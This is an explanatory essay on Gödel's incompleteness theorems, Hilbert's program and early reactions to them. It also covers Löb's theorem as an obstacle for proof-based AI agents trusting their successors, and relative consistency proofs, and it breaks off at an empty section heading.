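# How logicians responded to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and what their responses teach about agents that reason about themselves

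## What did Hilbert want proved, and what did Gödel rule out?

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. Both concern formal theories, which are sets of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. His first theorem is that any such theory that contains enough arithmetic and meets a mild soundness condition leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. His second theorem is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. The second theorem ended the original form of the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to secure all of mathematics by proving it free of contradiction. Logicians have since worked out a range of substitutes for that plan. Much later, theorists of artificial agents met a related limit when they asked how a machine that acts on proofs could trust a successor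 that reasons as it does.

### Two theories of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and equality, and for the logical words, including "for all numbers" and "there is a number". Its axioms fix how the basic operations behave. For every formula A(x) there is also an axiom of induction: if A holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theory is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

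Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is much weaker. In PRA, one can state that there is a number with some property only by giving a bound on that number. PRA has a symbol for every primitive recursive function, meaning one that can be built up by giving its value at 0 and a rule that computes the value at n+1 from the value at n. Multiplication is an example, since 0 × m is 0 and (n+1) × m is m + (n × m). PRA allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers, which one can decide by calculation once numerals replace the variables.

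### Hilbert's two demands

Hilbert put the consistency of the axioms for the real numbers second on his list of 23 problems in 1900. Bertrand Russell soon found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logical system, which showed that the danger of inconsistency was real. By 1920 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was urging colleagues to give up much of their reasoning about infinite collections, and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl had joined him. *Hilbert's Program Revisited* (Raatikainen 2003) points out that Hilbert's main concern was to defend ordinary logic, more than any exotic axiom of set theory. He wanted to keep the law that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it.

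Hilbert wanted mathematicians to write all of mathematics down as a formal theory, and then to prove that theory consistent using only what he called finitary reasoning. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, traces this proposal to three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921.

Finitary reasoning was the part of mathematics that Hilbert thought no critic could doubt. Its objects are finite strings of strokes, so that ||| is the number 3, and one can see that || followed by ||| gives the same string as ||| followed by ||. One may define operations by recursion and use induction on properties that a calculation can check, but one may not treat the numbers as a finished infinite whole. The claim that 1 + n = n + 1 for any given n is acceptable as a claim about any particular numeral. Its denial, that the equation fails for some n, has no finitary meaning, because nobody can try out all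 the numbers. Consistency has the acceptable form: given any list of formulas, that list is not a proof of 0 = 1. The question whether infinitary mathematics is consistent was therefore itself finitary, which made Hilbert's plan look feasible.

The attempts of the 1920s show what form a consistency proof was supposed to take. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays replaced quantifiers with special terms. For a formula A(x), the term εA stands for some number with property A, if there is one, and the only new axioms have the form "if A(t), then A(εA)". To rule out a proof of 0 = 1 that contains one such term, they first replaced the term with 0 throughout. Each new axiom in the proof then becomes "if A(t), then A(0)", whose truth can be calculated. If all of these are true, the proof derives 0 = 1 from true numerical statements by elementary logic, which is impossible. If one is false, then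 A(t) holds for the t in that axiom, and replacing the term with the value of that t instead makes every such axiom true. The proof would again derive 0 = 1 from true statements, so it cannot exist in either case.

The method becomes extremely complicated when terms are nested inside one another. Wilhelm Ackermann, another of Hilbert's collaborators, published a faulty consistency proof for a version of analysis and then devised a new procedure. In Bologna in 1928, Hilbert announced that Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory.

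### Why consistency would have been enough

Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to secure the consistency of analysis and not its truth. For one important class of statements, though, a finitary proof that a theory is consistent also shows that the statements it proves are true. Suppose an infinitary theory T proves that f(x) = g(x) for all x, where f and g are functions that anybody can calculate. (Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can take this form.) Now pick any numeral n.

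1. T proves f(n) = g(n), by putting n for x.
2. If the two sides in fact differed, a calculation would show it. T contains ordinary calculation, so T would also prove f(n) ≠ g(n).
3. T would then be inconsistent, and the finitary consistency proof excludes that.
4. So f(n) = g(n).

Each step here uses only finitary reasoning. So anyone who has a finitary proof that T is consistent can use T's infinite sets freely and rely on every universal equation T proves.

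The argument appears in a lecture that Hilbert published in 1928, and the logician Georg Kreisel later interpreted the whole program in its light. Raatikainen considers that reading anachronistic because the argument appears only in that late lecture. He guesses that Hilbert simply assumed finitary mathematics could settle every finitary question, in which case it would follow immediately that consistency and truth coincide for such statements. The argument's four steps hold whichever account of Hilbert's reasons is right.

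### Turning proofs into numbers

PA's formulas are about numbers, so expressing consistency, a fact about proofs, in PA requires a way to represent proofs as numbers. Gödel devised a code for this, which Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, a commentary on the 1931 paper. Gödel worked in a version of *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Alfred North Whitehead and Russell. He gave each symbol an odd number: 1 for the symbol 0, 3 for the successor symbol f, 5 for "not", and so on. A string of symbols with numbers a, b, c, ... then gets the code 2^a × 3^b × 5^c × ..., with one prime for each place in the string. For example, the string f0, which denotes the number 1, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Every number has only one prime factorization, so one can recover the string from its code. A proof is a list of formulas,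 and it gets a code in the same way.

Facts about proofs now become facts about numbers. Gödel defined 45 primitive recursive functions and relations, the last of which is the proof predicate, "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y". For any two numbers, a theory with enough arithmetic proves that this relation holds if it does, and proves that it fails if it doesn't. The 46th notion on Gödel's list, "y is provable", means that some x codes a proof of y. It is not primitive recursive, because nothing bounds the search for x.

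For a sentence P, let □P be the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a proof of P in T. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T.

A reflection principle is the statement □P → P, which means that if T proves P, then P is true. One can assert it for a single sentence or for all sentences of some kind. Con(T) is the instance in which P is 0 = 1, since "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". Raatikainen notes that reflection for all universal equations is equivalent to Con(T) under rather weak assumptions. The reason is essentially the four-step argument above.

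Reflection principles make precise what Hilbert hoped to gain. Suppose a weak, trusted theory F proves □P → P, where □P means that P is provable in some strong theory T. If someone finds a proof of P in T, F can check that proof and so prove □P. F then proves P itself, so we can accept P without believing the axioms of T.

### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal theory T that contains enough arithmetic to verify calculations in the way just described. For each such T there is a sentence G such that T does not prove G if T is consistent, and does not prove ¬G if T is ω-consistent. A theory is ω-consistent, which is a stronger condition than consistency, if there is no property A for which it proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on while also proving that not every number has A. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence to show that consistency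 alone is enough for incompleteness.

To build G, we start with the formula A(x), which means "substituting the number x for the variable in the formula with code x gives a sentence that has no proof in T". This formula has its own code, p, and G is the sentence A(p). G therefore means that substituting p into the formula with code p gives a sentence that has no proof in T. That sentence is G itself, so T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G.

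Suppose T proved G. Some number would code the proof, and T could verify this, so T would prove □G. T would also prove ¬□G from G, so it would be inconsistent. Suppose instead that T is consistent and proves ¬G. Then T also proves □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, since a consistent T cannot prove G, and T can prove of each number that it does not code such a proof. T is therefore ω-inconsistent. If T is consistent, G is true, because G states that it is unprovable in T, and the first case shows that it is.

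The second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent T does not prove Con(T). It needs slightly more from T, namely that T can reproduce simple reasoning about its own proofs. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, gives the standard conditions:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- T proves □P → □□P.

The idea of the proof is to carry out the first half of the first theorem inside T.

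1. T proves G → (□G → 0 = 1), because G is equivalent to ¬□G.
2. By the first condition and two uses of the second, T proves □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)).
3. By the third condition, T proves □G → □□G.
4. Putting these together, T proves □G → □(0 = 1). Turned round, this is Con(T) → ¬□G.
5. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, T proves Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, which only an inconsistent T can do. PA and the usual theories that extend it, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meet all three conditions. The third is the most laborious to check, taking about a dozen pages for PA.

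The theorem also shows that consistency guarantees little about statements other than universal equations. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so one can add the denial of Con(PA) as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The resulting theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, although no such number exists. A consistent theory can thus prove false existence claims, and someone who wants to rely on such claims needs a stronger reflection principle than Con(T). Martin Löb settled in 1955 which instances of reflection a theory can prove about itself.

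### What follows for Hilbert

A finitary proof that PA is consistent would show, for any given list of formulas, that the list is not a PA proof of 0 = 1. If PA can reproduce every step of that argument, then PA proves Con(PA), and by the second theorem PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent and finitary reasoning can be carried out in it, no finitary argument proves Con(PA). The same is true of Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent, because ZFC then does not prove Con(ZFC), and ZFC proves everything PA proves.

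A proof of Con(T) inside T would not have been reassuring, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. The real loss was the proof Hilbert wanted, which would have used a weak theory to show that a strong one is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out because the strong theory can already prove whatever the weak one can, and if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

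The conclusion assumes that finitary reasoning can be carried out in PA, or in whatever formal theory is in question. Nobody can prove this outright, because finitary reasoning is an informal notion that Hilbert explained mostly by examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes several attempts to define its limits. Charles Parsons excludes exponentiation. Mihai Ganea's analysis allows somewhat more, but still less than PRA. William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with PRA, which is the most widely accepted view. Kreisel's account is the broadest and extends to PA. The assumption holds on all of these accounts. It also holds for the strongest method in Ackermann's dissertation, which goes beyond PRA but not beyond PA. Whether Con(T) is the only fair way to express consistency is a separate dispute, which Sergei Artemov has recently reopened.

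Kreisel and Tait disagreed about reflection. Kreisel argued that a finitary thinker who has shown that PRA proves every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), ... may accept the general statement A(x), then extend PRA and repeat the step. Tait replied that this requires trusting PRA as a whole. A finitary thinker can accept each definition by recursion as it comes, but cannot state that all such definitions are legitimate, because that statement uses the general notion of a function. Tait's objection seems right as an account of Hilbert's standpoint. It also distinguishes accepting each statement a theory proves from accepting that the theory is sound, which are easily confused.

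Some logicians think the first theorem was already enough to defeat Hilbert's program. Craig Smoryński's version of the argument, which Zach sets out, starts with a formal theory S that captures finitary mathematics and its Gödel sentence G. G is a universal statement of a kind that a finitary thinker understands, but S does not prove it. Full infinitary mathematics does, because it proves that S is consistent. Infinitary mathematics therefore proves new sentences of the finitary kind, which means it is not conservative over finitary mathematics. Michael Detlefsen objects that Hilbert needed only the absence of conflict between the two. Raatikainen replies by quoting Hilbert's demand in 1926 that finite processes replace infinite ones with "precisely the same results". That makes Detlefsen's view hard to defend as a reading of Hilbert, though a modern defender of the program could ask for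 less than Hilbert did.

Raatikainen adds an argument that doesn't depend on the details of Con(T). Hilbert seems to have expected finitary mathematics to prove the consistency of every consistent theory. If a formal theory could do that, we could decide whether any logical formula is contradictory by searching for a refutation and a consistency proof in parallel until we found one or the other. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such decision procedure exists. Like Smoryński's, this argument assumes that some formal theory captures finitary reasoning, though that theory need not be PA.

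### The first reactions, 1930 to 1934

Gödel announced his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, with von Neumann in the audience. On 20 November von Neumann wrote to him that he had found a further result, that the consistency of a system covered by the theorem cannot be proved within that system. Gödel replied that he had known this for about three months, and could point to a short abstract published in October. In *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, a study of Gödel's shorthand notebooks, von Plato argues that the typescript the journal received on 17 November did not contain the section on this second theorem, and that Gödel added it in a hurry after von Neumann's letter. The published paper only sketches the second theorem's proof. Gödel promised the details in a second part, which he never wrote.

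Von Neumann held that any argument Brouwer's school would accept can be formalized, and by 29 November he had concluded that "there is no rigorous justification for classical mathematics". Gödel disagreed. In a draft reply to von Neumann's first letter, he wrote that the theorem excludes only a consistency proof for a system within that system, and that Hilbert's point of view "has in no way been refuted". In January 1931 he drafted a more careful reason, which was that every constructive proof fits into some formal system but no single formal system contains them all. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions*, Gödel notes that Hilbert's standpoint requires only a consistency proof by finite means, and that there might be finite proofs which his system cannot express. Bernays wrote to Gödel on 18 January 1931 that von Neumann's assumption would make a finitary consistency proof impossible,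 but he regarded the assumption as "in no way settled".

Von Neumann spent the last quarter of his Berlin lectures that winter on Gödel's results. He also found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure, on which Hilbert had based his announcement in Bologna.

Hilbert tried to get around the theorem in two papers of 1931. He proposed a new rule of inference: when a finitary argument shows that A(n) holds for each numeral n, one may adopt "for all x, A(x)" as an axiom. No computer can in general recognize which axioms this rule admits, so the result is not a formal theory in the sense that Gödel's theorems require, and they might not apply to it. Bernays also considered this option, but he had no example of a finitary method that PA could not reproduce, and he believed that every method used up to then could be formalized in PA. Zach reports that from about 1934 almost everyone accepted that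 the methods which counted as finitary before Gödel all fit inside PA. Von Neumann was therefore right about the question as Hilbert had posed it. This did not contradict Gödel's remark that no one system contains every constructive proof, which left open the possibility of consistency proofs by methods that are constructive but not finitary in the old sense.

Hilbert was no longer active in the field, and Bernays alone prepared the two volumes of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, published under both their names in 1934 and 1939. The second volume contains the first detailed proof of the second incompleteness theorem and a sketch of Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent. Gentzen's proof uses one principle that PA cannot prove.

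## Why does an agent that must trust its successor meet the same limit?

A machine that acts on proofs in a theory T relies on T to prove only true things. If it builds a successor that also acts on proofs in T, it needs grounds for relying on the successor's proofs too. The obvious grounds would be the reflection principle □P → P (if T proves P, then P) for every sentence P that the successor might prove. But Löb's theorem shows that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P.

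### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The converse is trivial, because if T proves P, it also proves "if Q, then P" for any Q. T therefore proves reflection for its own theorems and no other sentences.

The proof uses the same three conditions on □ as the second incompleteness theorem, numbered here in the order given earlier. It also needs a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P). L means "if T proves this sentence, then P", and the method that produced Gödel's sentence G also produces L.

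1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → P)), by condition 1.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → P), by condition 2.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by condition 2 again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by condition 3.
6. T proves □L → □P, from steps 4 and 5.
7. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. With step 6, T proves □L → P.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to □L → P.
9. T proves □L, by condition 1.
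10. T proves P, from steps 7 and 9.

*Löb’s Lemma*, an online exposition, recommends separating the part of the proof that uses the hypothesis from the part that does not. Here, steps 1 to 6 hold for every sentence P, and only step 7 uses the hypothesis.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. Reflection for this P amounts to Con(T), so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1.

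Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add ¬P to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove P. This statement is equivalent to the consistency of the extended theory, since T proves P exactly when adding ¬P leads to a contradiction. The extended theory thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and T proves P.

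The restriction covers even sentences that T can refute. PA proves that 7 × 8 is not 57. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove "if PA proves that 7 × 8 = 57, then 7 × 8 = 57", because it would then prove the false equation. To rule out a PA proof of the equation, one needs Con(PA) as well as the refutation. Likewise, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture, which is still an open question.

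### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to machines that build other machines, in a draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, introduces "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve building very similar agents with similar goals. The name comes from the repeating pattern that such agents would create.

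A simplified version of their agent has a goal, a list of possible actions and a complete description of a deterministic world. For each action a, let Safe(a) be the sentence stating that the result of a meets the goal. (The draft also allows actions that change nothing of importance.) The agent takes action a only after finding a proof of Safe(a) in T. One possible action is to build a successor with the same goal and rule.

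The parent cannot foresee which actions the successor will take, since the point of building it is to find plans that the parent has not found. So the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can try to do so as follows:

1. By reading the successor's program, the parent proves in T that, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then □Safe(a).
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs a proof in T that, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then Safe(a).
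3. To get from the statement it has to the statement it needs, the parent needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) only if T proves Safe(a). T would already have to prove the safety of every action that the successor might take.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Proving the statement in line 2 another way does not help. Suppose the successor's program guarantees that it takes some action b if T proves Safe(b), and the parent has proved that the successor takes b only if b is safe. Together these give a proof in T of □Safe(b) → Safe(b), and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of Safe(b). So the parent can approve this successor only if T already proves that b is safe.

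The link with Gödel is clearest when b is plainly harmful. Suppose b is wrecking the laboratory, and T proves ¬Safe(b). The successor will wreck the laboratory only if T also proves Safe(b), which requires T to be inconsistent. A human engineer would dismiss this possibility, but the parent acts only on proofs in T, so to rule it out the parent would have to prove in T that T is consistent.

An agent could take any action, even wrecking the laboratory, if the rule of action were loosened so that an action passes when it is safe or when T proves that it passes. In symbols, the looser rule is Pass(a) ↔ (Safe(a) ∨ □Pass(a)), and an agent may take any action for which it proves Pass(a). This rule is tempting because □Pass(a) → Pass(a) follows at once from the definition, so a parent could accept the successor's proofs. But T proves that implication for every action a, and by Löb's theorem it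 therefore also proves Pass(a) for every a.

Another repair allows any finite depth of proof. An agent may take an action a if it proves that, for some number k, "T proves that T proves that ... Safe(a)" holds with k layers of "T proves that". The parent can then show that the successor acts only if T proves that such a k exists. But the parent still cannot conclude that it does, because that step again requires reflection for T.

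*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the problem to a game for a sequence of agents that all use PA. Each agent can continue, quit or explode. The agent considers possible payoffs from the highest down and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least that payoff. Ideally, every agent would continue and leave the next move to its successor, but the post's first result gives a condition under which self-trust fails. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the detailed design in the 2013 draft.

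### The descending chain

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states roughly that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. That suggests giving the parent a stronger theory than the successor. Let T0 be PA. Let T1 be PA with a new axiom for every sentence P, stating that if PA proves P, then P. Let T2 add the same kind of axiom for T1, T3 for T2, and so on. If everything PA proves is true, then so are the new axioms of T1 and of every later theory in the series.

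Suppose an agent uses T3 and considers building a successor that uses T2. The agent proves from the successor's program that the successor takes an action a only if T2 proves Safe(a). T3 has the axiom "if T2 proves Safe(a), then Safe(a)", so the agent concludes that every action the successor takes is safe, and it builds the successor. (If there are infinitely many possible actions, the added axioms must also cover formulas with a variable, but the argument is the same.) The successor can then approve an agent that uses T1, and that agent can approve one that uses PA.

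| Theory the agent uses | Reflection it can prove within the chain | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | for T2, T1 and T0 | one that uses T2 |
| T2 | for T1 and T0 | one that uses T1 |
| T1 | for T0 | one that uses T0 |
| T0 (PA) | none | none with PA's strength |

The last agent can still build successors that use weaker theories, because PA proves reflection for versions of itself with restricted induction. But it cannot approve in advance another agent that acts on PA proofs.

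Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the line. An agent that uses T100 begins a line with 100 hand-overs. Combining all the theories T0, T1, T2, ... gives a single theory, Tω, which contains the reflection axioms for each of them. An agent that uses Tω can therefore approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, but it has to pick one. If it picks T1,000,000, the line ends after a million further steps. The series can continue beyond Tω, with the later theories labelled by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. But each successor's theory would have a smaller ordinal than the one before, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the line would still end.

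Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. For any given height of tree, PA proves that the player wins whichever heads he cuts, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. T1 does, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height and that what PA proves is true. A parent that uses T1 can therefore prove that the player wins for every height of tree, while its successor, which uses PA, cannot.

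The chain also appears in software for checking proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked with HOL, a system of higher-order logic, and built a copy (inner HOL) inside the original (outer HOL). They justified reflection from the copy to the original by assuming that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. Outer HOL can use that assumption to accept what inner HOL proves, but inner HOL cannot use it again to justify a further copy. They therefore developed an extension that permits several rounds of reflection. They had in mind a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always satisfying some safety property.

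Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the descent. One of them is parametric polymorphism, in which the theory allows a number of further steps but cannot determine how many. They claim only that this shows the obstacle can be avoided in principle and leaves "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence" partly unsolved.

### Checking proofs as they arrive

Despite Löb's theorem, the parent can still use proofs that it has checked. Suppose the successor sends the parent a proof of Safe(a) in T. The parent can check it line by line, which takes far less ingenuity than finding it. If the proof is correct, the parent now has its own proof of Safe(a) and may take the action without needing the general principle that whatever T proves is true. The parent can therefore leave all the searching to a faster machine, as long as it checks each proof before anyone acts on it.

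This works only while the parent remains in place to do the checking. If the agent rewrites itself, the new version replaces the old one and no checker is left. Even a parent that survives may be too slow to check the successor's proofs before it needs to act. Before building the successor, a parent could also simulate it in full and check each action, but the parent would then have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance.

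### Why Yudkowsky and his colleagues want approval in advance

In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein expect that people will not build a superintelligent system directly, but may build a less capable system that goes on to create or become one. The reliability of the final system would then depend on how well the first one reasoned about its replacements. They contrast checking a military drone with checking an artificial general that must run a whole war. One might use current methods to check that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but checking the general is a different kind of problem because it will come up with strategies that nobody anticipated.

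If a parent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict machines more intelligent than themselves. A parent can still reason about its successor's behaviour in general terms, without computing each action, which Soares and Fallenstein call "Vingean reflection". The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue reasoned this way. They could not predict its moves, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its program that it was trying to win.

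The usual theory of rational choice, expected utility maximization, gives little help here. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, points out that the theory does not respect the Vingean principle. An agent that can truly maximize expected utility already reasons perfectly, so it cannot gain by improving its reasoning. Formal proof lets a parent establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they consider proof the best available model of this kind of abstract reasoning.

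*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a further reason to prefer proofs to tests. Small risks accumulate when a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rewrites is about 63%. Testing leaves some risk at each rewrite, whereas a proof's conclusion is true if its axioms are true and its steps are correct, however many rewrites it covers. The post adds that early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, which behaves predictably enough for proofs to apply. The risk then lies in the axioms and the description of the chip, where a single mistake could affect every rewrite.

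The post also concedes that the model is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". It defends the model with an analogy to chess. A method for playing perfectly with unlimited computing power is very different from Deep Blue, but someone who could not describe even that method would not understand the game well enough to build a practical player. The analogy supports studying the simple case, but leaves open whether trained systems, which do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, face this obstacle. Agents that use probabilities also need separate treatment, and the 2013 draft left open the problem of finding a decision rule for them.

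### Is this too much to ask of trust?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online post, argues that the problem comes from a bad definition of trust. A theory is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols refer to. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason correctly from those rules and still reach false conclusions about a game. No theory can guarantee by its own rules that its symbols fit the world, and we can see this without Löb's theorem.

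The post's author concludes that any agent that acts on its own reasoning must already believe, without proof, that the reasoning is sound. On this view, the belief covers every correct proof in the agent's theory, whoever finds it, so the parent can accept a successor's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own. In the comments, the author grants that the 2013 paper's mathematics is correct and disputes only its relevance. The author argues that one should give up a definition of trust if it implies that an agent does not trust itself.

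A commenter replies that the post never says how the agent uses this extra belief. Call the agent's theory T. If the agent adds "T is sound" to T as an axiom, it has a stronger theory. It can now trust agents that use T, but not agents that use the same stronger theory it does. This is the first step of the descending chain. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's decisions, the agent behaves as before and still cannot approve its successor.

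The post's author then proposes that both agents hold the stronger theory but accept only proofs in T. The commenter replies that this leaves two options, neither of which helps. If the parent may use the stronger theory to decide whether to build the successor, but the successor may act only on proofs in T, the parent has made its successor weaker than itself. If the parent is also limited to T, it cannot prove that delegation is safe. The commenter adds that a willingness to accept any proof in T that someone presents does not remove the obstacle, which concerns proofs the parent has not yet seen. The commenter defines trust as a willingness to hand over a critical task. If a design cannot trust a copy of itself in this sense, the commenter counts that against the design and sees no reason to change the definition.

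The commenter later withdrew part of this, writing that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, and that the 2013 paper claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. That concession is fair, but it does not supply the missing design. Löb's theorem still applies to any agent that may build a successor only after proving in T that the successor's actions will be safe, whatever else the agent believes.

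The objection is more persuasive as advice to change the rule of action. A designer could let each agent build any successor that provably follows the same rule and uses the same T. The parent then needs to prove only facts about the successor's program, which it can do in T. If T is sound, no agent in the line acts on a false proof of safety. But under this rule, no later agent can replace T with a better theory. The rule also gives the parent no proof that delegating will achieve the goal, and the parent would need that proof to make delegation one step in a larger plan. And the rule works only if T is sound, which the designer has to accept on grounds outside T.

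## What does a relative consistency proof establish?

Anyone who relies on a theory T needs grounds for it from outside T, such as another theory S that people already accept. In a relative consistency proof, a weak theory such as PRA proves Con(S) → Con(T), so T is consistent if S is. The usual method is to describe a procedure that turns any proof of 0 = 1 in T into a proof of 0 = 1 in S, and to prove in PRA that the procedure always works.

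Mathematicians used this method before Gödel. Zach explains that one can show the axioms of geometry are consistent by interpreting them in the real plane, where a point is a pair of real numbers and a line is an equation. Each axiom then becomes a theorem about real numbers, so a contradiction in geometry would produce one in the theory of the reals. Hilbert wanted a direct proof for the reals themselves, one that did not reduce their consistency to that of another theory.

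Gödel's second theorem permits relative consistency proofs because Con(S) → Con(T) yields Con(T) only when combined with Con(S). But the theorem restricts the choice of S. For instance, PA proves Con(PRA). If PRA proved Con(PRA) → Con(PA), then PA would prove Con(PA) and would be inconsistent. In general, if T is consistent and proves Con(S), then PRA cannot prove Con(S) → Con(T).

### From classical to intuitionistic arithmetic

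Heyting arithmetic, or HA, has the same arithmetical axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, the logic of Brouwer's school. This logic has no general law "A or ¬A". An intuitionist who asserts "A or B" must be able to establish one of the two, and one who asserts that some number has a property must be able to find such a number. ¬A means that A leads to a contradiction. A implies ¬¬A, but ¬¬A does not in general imply A, because showing that nobody can refute A does not prove A.

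In 1933 Gödel published a translation that takes each formula A to a formula A′, such that PA proves A exactly when HA proves A′. Gentzen found the result independently and withdrew his paper when he learned of Gödel's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*. In a common modern form, the clauses are:

- An equation stays as it is.
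- (A ∧ B)′ is A′ ∧ B′, (A → B)′ is A′ → B′, and (¬A)′ is ¬A′.
- (∀x A)′ is ∀x A′, where ∀x means "for all numbers x".
- (A ∨ B)′ is ¬(¬A′ ∧ ¬B′).
- (∃x A)′ is ¬∀x ¬A′, where ∃x means "there is a number x".

Only the clauses for "or" and "there is" change anything. In classical logic A and A′ are equivalent, but for an intuitionist A′ may be the weaker claim.

The translation of A ∨ ¬A is ¬(¬A′ ∧ ¬¬A′), which means only that ¬A′ and its negation do not both hold. HA proves this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that both hold, and the proof does not require knowing whether A is true.

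To translate whole proofs, we need HA to prove ¬¬A′ → A′ for every formula A. This holds for equations because HA proves that any two numbers are equal or unequal. It holds for formulas that begin with ¬, including the translations of "or" and "there is" statements, because intuitionistic logic reduces three negations to one. For a conjunction, ¬¬(B′ ∧ C′) implies ¬¬B′ and ¬¬C′, which give B′ and C′ if the result already holds for the shorter formulas B and C. Implications and universal statements work similarly.

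Now take any proof in PA and translate each line.

1. The axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication contain neither "or" nor "there is", so they do not change, and HA has them too.
2. The induction axiom for A becomes the induction axiom for A′, which HA also has.
3. Most rules of logic carry over directly. Proof by cases, which infers C from A ∨ B, A → C and B → C, takes more work. In HA, suppose ¬C′. Then ¬A′ and ¬B′ follow, because A′ or B′ would each give C′. This contradicts ¬(¬A′ ∧ ¬B′). So ¬¬C′ holds, and C′ follows by the fact above.
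4. Wherever the PA proof uses A ∨ ¬A, we insert HA's proof of its translation.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 is an equation, so its translation is 0 = 1. A proof of 0 = 1 in PA therefore becomes a proof of 0 = 1 in HA.

A computer could carry out this rewriting, and PRA can verify that it works, so PRA proves Con(HA) → Con(PA). The converse is immediate because every proof in HA is also a proof in PA. Moot and Retoré (2016), in *Classical Logic and Intuitionistic Logic*, write out formal derivations for the purely logical part, which they say textbooks often leave to the reader. Other translations also give this result. Ferreira and Oliva (2011), in *On Various Negative Translations*, compare several and present them as simplifications of Andrey Kolmogorov's earlier translation, which adds a double negation to every part of a formula.

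The translation also shows that HA proves every theorem A of PA that contains neither "or" nor "there is", because A′ is then A itself. An intuitionist who accepts HA must therefore accept any universal equation that PA proves, even if the proof uses excluded middle. Hilbert's school had tended to equate finitary with intuitionistic reasoning, until the translation showed that HA is as strong as PA, and therefore much stronger than PRA.

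### Choice and the continuum

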